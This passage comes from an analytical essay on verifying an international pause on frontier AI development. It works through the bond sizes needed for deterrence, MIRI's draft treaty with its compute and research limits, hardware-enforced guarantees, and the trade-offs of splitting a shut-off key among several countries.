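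Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage, John's son, and he was also unwilling to carry out his threat. A programmed sanction would have solved the second problem, because nobody has to decide to carry it out, but it would not have made John value his son more.

### How large a bond has to be

Raub's condition assumes that a cheat always loses the hostage. Inspectors will miss some breaches, so a bond has to be larger to make up for the times when the cheat gets away with it. Let G be the gain from a breach, B the bond, and p the chance that somebody detects the breach and the cheat forfeits the bond. A party that cares only about its average result will keep its promise if

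p × B > G.

Suppose the gain from cheating is 10 and the chance of detection is 25 per cent. The bond then has to be larger than 10 / 0.25 = 40. With a bond of exactly 40, a party that cheated four times would gain 40 and on average lose one bond of 40, so it would break even.

In this calculation, the cheat keeps the gain even after inspectors catch it. If inspectors can also take the gain away, for example by stopping the training run before it produces a useful model, the cheat gains 10 only in the 75 per cent of cases in which it escapes. The bond then needs to exceed 7.5 / 0.25 = 30. A lock that inspectors can close quickly therefore reduces the money each side must deposit.

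More inspections have a similar effect. Four independent inspections, each with a 25 per cent chance of catching a cheat, have a combined chance of about 68 per cent, and a bond of 15 is enough. Treating the inspections as independent is optimistic, because a cheat who fools one inspector may know how to fool the other three.

False alarms make a bond less effective. If an honest party has a chance f of losing its bond by mistake, honesty costs it f × B on average, and the condition becomes

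(p − f) × B > G.

With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the bond in the example has to rise from 40 to 50. An honest party would then lose 2.5 on average, so it should refuse unless the agreement is worth more to it than that.

No party can deposit more than it has, which limits the breaches that a bond can deter. A bond as large as the Russian assets that Western governments froze in 2022, roughly €260 billion, would deter only breaches worth less than €65 billion if the chance of detection were 25 per cent. A government that expected superintelligence to give it power over every rival would value superintelligence at far more than that, and might expect to recover the money afterwards. Bonds are more promising for smaller temptations, such as a company's wish to publish its model weights.

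The average also leaves out the parties' attitudes to risk. A cautious government might keep its promise to protect a bond of 30, while a desperate one might break its promise and risk losing a bond of 100. The other side has to guess which kind of government it is dealing with, as Stephen had to guess how much John loved his son.

### A treaty on chips and research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, have drafted a treaty that tries to cover the promise about research as well as the one about training. They work at MIRI, and they believe that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could lead to human extinction. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards it, potentially for decades, while people go on using existing AI models. The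 draft sets four limits, which Scher and colleagues describe as guesses that need further study:

| Limit | What the draft requires |
|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train a new model |
| 10^23 FLOP | Nobody may use more than this to train an existing model further |
| 10^22 FLOP | Anyone who wants to use more must first submit the code and data for approval |
| 16 H100s, or equivalent | Owners must keep any larger cluster in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor it |

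The limits are meant to work together. Sixteen H100s using a fast, low-precision number format at half its rated speed need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. An owner with an undeclared cluster of that size could train a small model, but training a forbidden one would be impractical. The strict limit is slightly below what DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-V3, so it would have ruled out some 2025 models.

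Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research, but they think the compute limits would fail without it. If methods kept improving 3-fold a year, after 4.2 years a developer could get as much from 10^22 FLOP, which requires no approval, as from 10^24 FLOP today. Lowering the limits to keep up would eventually mean monitoring ordinary consumers' computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

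They also worry that the compute needed to build AI could drop suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut it by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate, and a breakthrough of that size might come with little warning. Researchers could also find a way to build AI that needs far less compute than current methods. The draft therefore restricts work on better training methods, on training across scattered sites and on more efficient AI chips, which would be easier to hide because they use less electricity. It exempts research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis.

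Detection would rely mostly on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people in the world with the budget for a leading model. Governments could interview such people, follow their employment and offer asylum to those who report a violation. Under the draft, the response to open defiance begins with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, the draft allows sabotage, chip seizures and military strikes, and its members agree not to retaliate against a measured strike.

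One advantage of this design is that it doesn't rely on chips to control things they can't. It also doesn't depend on unfinished hardware, because inspectors would at first work inside the data centres. Scher and colleagues estimate that chips good enough to replace much of this physical monitoring are two to five years away.

One objection is that the smallest clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues say that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to locate and those with 10,000 probably are too, but that it is unclear whether governments could find one with 1,000, and finding one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Yet the draft sets its limit at 16. Scher and colleagues reply that sales records, informants and police work can help, and they don't expect many loose chips to be missing from the records once governments have catalogued the larger clusters. They concede that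 a few researchers with common hardware might escape notice.

Another objection is that the two leading members, the United States and China, could each block inspections on their own territory. An executive council decides on short-notice inspections of suspected sites. It initially has only these two members and acts by consensus, and the draft makes no exception for a site in a member's own country. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote against it. The draft gives Washington and Beijing all the information that the coalition collects and leaves the rest of the verification to their intelligence agencies. If an agency finds signs of a violation and the other government denies it, the remaining options are pressure, withdrawal and force.

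A member could also leave, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and, in that time, hand over its large clusters or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this would be hard to enforce. North Korea withdrew from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the sanctions that followed did not end its weapons programme. Because the draft lets members keep their chips, a government that left and refused to give them up might make progress quickly. If members had destroyed the chips and the factories, that government might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but everyone would lose the benefits of the chips in the meantime.

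### Leaving more to the hardware

Petrie and colleagues propose flexible guarantees, which a secure processor sealed in with each chip would enforce. The processor reveals so little about the owner's work that a government could allow it in a data centre where it would never admit a foreign inspector. Scher and Thiergart, who are otherwise cautious about unfinished technology, think engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

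The device controls only the chip in its enclosure. An update could lower the permitted size of a training run as methods improved, but it would not affect research on an old server or what researchers already know.

Al Ramiah and colleagues rely less on any single device. They compare the technical, tracking and legal parts of their pause button to the legs of a tripod, which falls over if someone removes one. They also compare the pause button to income tax, which employers deduct from wages before the tax office audits the accounts and collects whatever is missing. A cap in the chip is like the deduction, while seizing illegal chips or fining a data centre is like collecting the missing tax.

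Governments would probably find their proposal easier to accept than MIRI's, because it doesn't ask them to police what scientists study. It could also affect fewer owners. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, as examples from existing proposals, limits of 10^25 FLOP for a training run and 10^20 operations a second for a cluster. The second limit is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, more than 6,000 times MIRI's limit.

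Al Ramiah and colleagues accept that better methods will make any fixed limit obsolete. They suggest that an expert panel lower the limit whenever a model reaches a given level on a broad set of tests with less compute than before. But the panel would learn of a new method only after somebody had used it and shown the results, which a secret project would not do. Because the panel would always be reacting to the last improvement, the limit would need the wide safety margin that Al Ramiah and colleagues recommend.

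The longer a pause lasts, the further its compute limit has to fall. If efficiency rises 3-fold a year, a five-year pause requires a limit 243 times lower by the end, which is difficult but conceivable. After twenty years the limit would have to be about 3.5 billion times lower. MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP would shrink to what one H100 can compute in about a third of a second. The trend probably won't continue that far, but the shrinking limit is why people who want a pause of decades also want to restrict research. A government that wants two or three years to repair its computer systems could reasonably decide that restricting research isn't worth the drawbacks.

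### Who is exposed

A lock or a bond can secure an actor's promise only if the actor depends on something that others control. A cloud company in Malaysia buys its chips from Nvidia and keeps its money in banks that need access to dollars. American officials can threaten both the chip supply and the banks' access to dollars, so the company has strong reasons to keep a promise to them. The United States and China are much less exposed to such threats because they have their own experts, banks and armies, and both design AI chips. However, the United States still depends on factories in Taiwan, and China's best chips have been inferior to Nvidia's.

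Poverty can also protect an actor from sanctions. North Korea trades little and has few savings abroad, so further sanctions can't take much from it. It is more exposed in AI, since it can't make advanced chips and would have to smuggle or rent them.

An agreement that relied on existing dependence would therefore bind the Malaysian company more tightly than the two leading powers. This is a problem because MIRI's agreement is mainly meant to restrain those two powers. Scher and colleagues recognise that powerful states will join only if the agreement serves their security and economic interests.

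Those two governments could deliberately make themselves more exposed. Scher and colleagues list three ways to do this, which they leave out of the draft itself:

1. Each government installs a switch in its large clusters with which the other can shut them off permanently.
2. Manufacturers build new chips that need continuing approval from several countries, so that the others can stop the chips of a country that leaves.
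3. Both move important AI hardware to third countries, where the host could confiscate or destroy it.

In all three, each side gives the other a means of hurting it, as the prisoner does when he confesses to his kidnapper. But the third option needs hosts that could resist pressure from both superpowers, and the Iranian strikes on Amazon's sites in the Emirates show that a host may be unable to protect the hardware. Approval from several countries is probably the most practical option, because it can start with new chips and does not depend on soldiers guarding the hardware.

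Other countries would have less choice. The draft lets members buy AI chips freely from each other, but the United States and China must both agree before anyone sells chip-making equipment, even to another member. This requirement would prevent a country from joining, building up its own factories and then leaving. It would also keep most members dependent on factories abroad. Countries outside the agreement could normally buy neither the chips nor the equipment.

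### What the keyholders could do

An actor that is exposed to a keyholder has to worry about the keyholder's decisions as well as its own promises. Under MIRI's draft treaty, a university in Brazil that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one, both physically present, and either could refuse. The coalition may make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine, but the American and Chinese governments can each veto them. Together, the two governments can also amend the treaty, while other members can only make recommendations.

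Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence would be worse, because it might leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology. They also suggest limits on official powers and more openness to prevent abuse. The comparison persuades someone who thinks superintelligence is near. But a Brazilian minister who expects AI to develop like earlier technologies would see two foreign governments holding a veto over Brazilian research, and might wonder whether they would use it in a trade dispute.

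Dividing the key among more countries would help somewhat. Suppose chips need signatures from k of n keyholders to keep running, so any n − k + 1 keyholders can stop them by refusing to sign. If there are five keyholders and the chips need three signatures, it takes three refusals to stop them, and a country that cheats can carry on if three keyholders are willing to sign for it. If the chips need four signatures, the cheating country must find four willing keyholders, but any two can shut down an innocent country. Raising k makes it harder for a country to get away with cheating but easier for a few keyholders to abuse the lock, and no choice of k avoids both problems.

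The calculation also assumes that the keyholders decide independently. Five countries that all depend on American chips or Chinese loans might vote as the United States or China wished. A split key protects well against one thief or one reckless official, but much less well against a group of governments that agree with each other.

Restricting what the key can do may protect weaker countries better than adding keyholders. Under Buterin's soft pause, the same signatures authorise every machine, so keyholders can't withhold authorisation from Brazil alone. The fallback rules that Petrie and colleagues propose would let a country keep running small clusters even if every keyholder turned against it. Both arrangements make it harder to punish a country that has cheated.

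The permanent shut-off switches would give the two leading powers a more dangerous kind of control over each other. In a crisis, each might be tempted to destroy the other's AI clusters, and would know that the other was tempted too. Each could still retaliate after losing its own clusters, which might make both hesitate. A mistaken warning would do great harm, since nobody could turn the chips back on. A licence that expires after a few weeks leaves time to discover the mistake.
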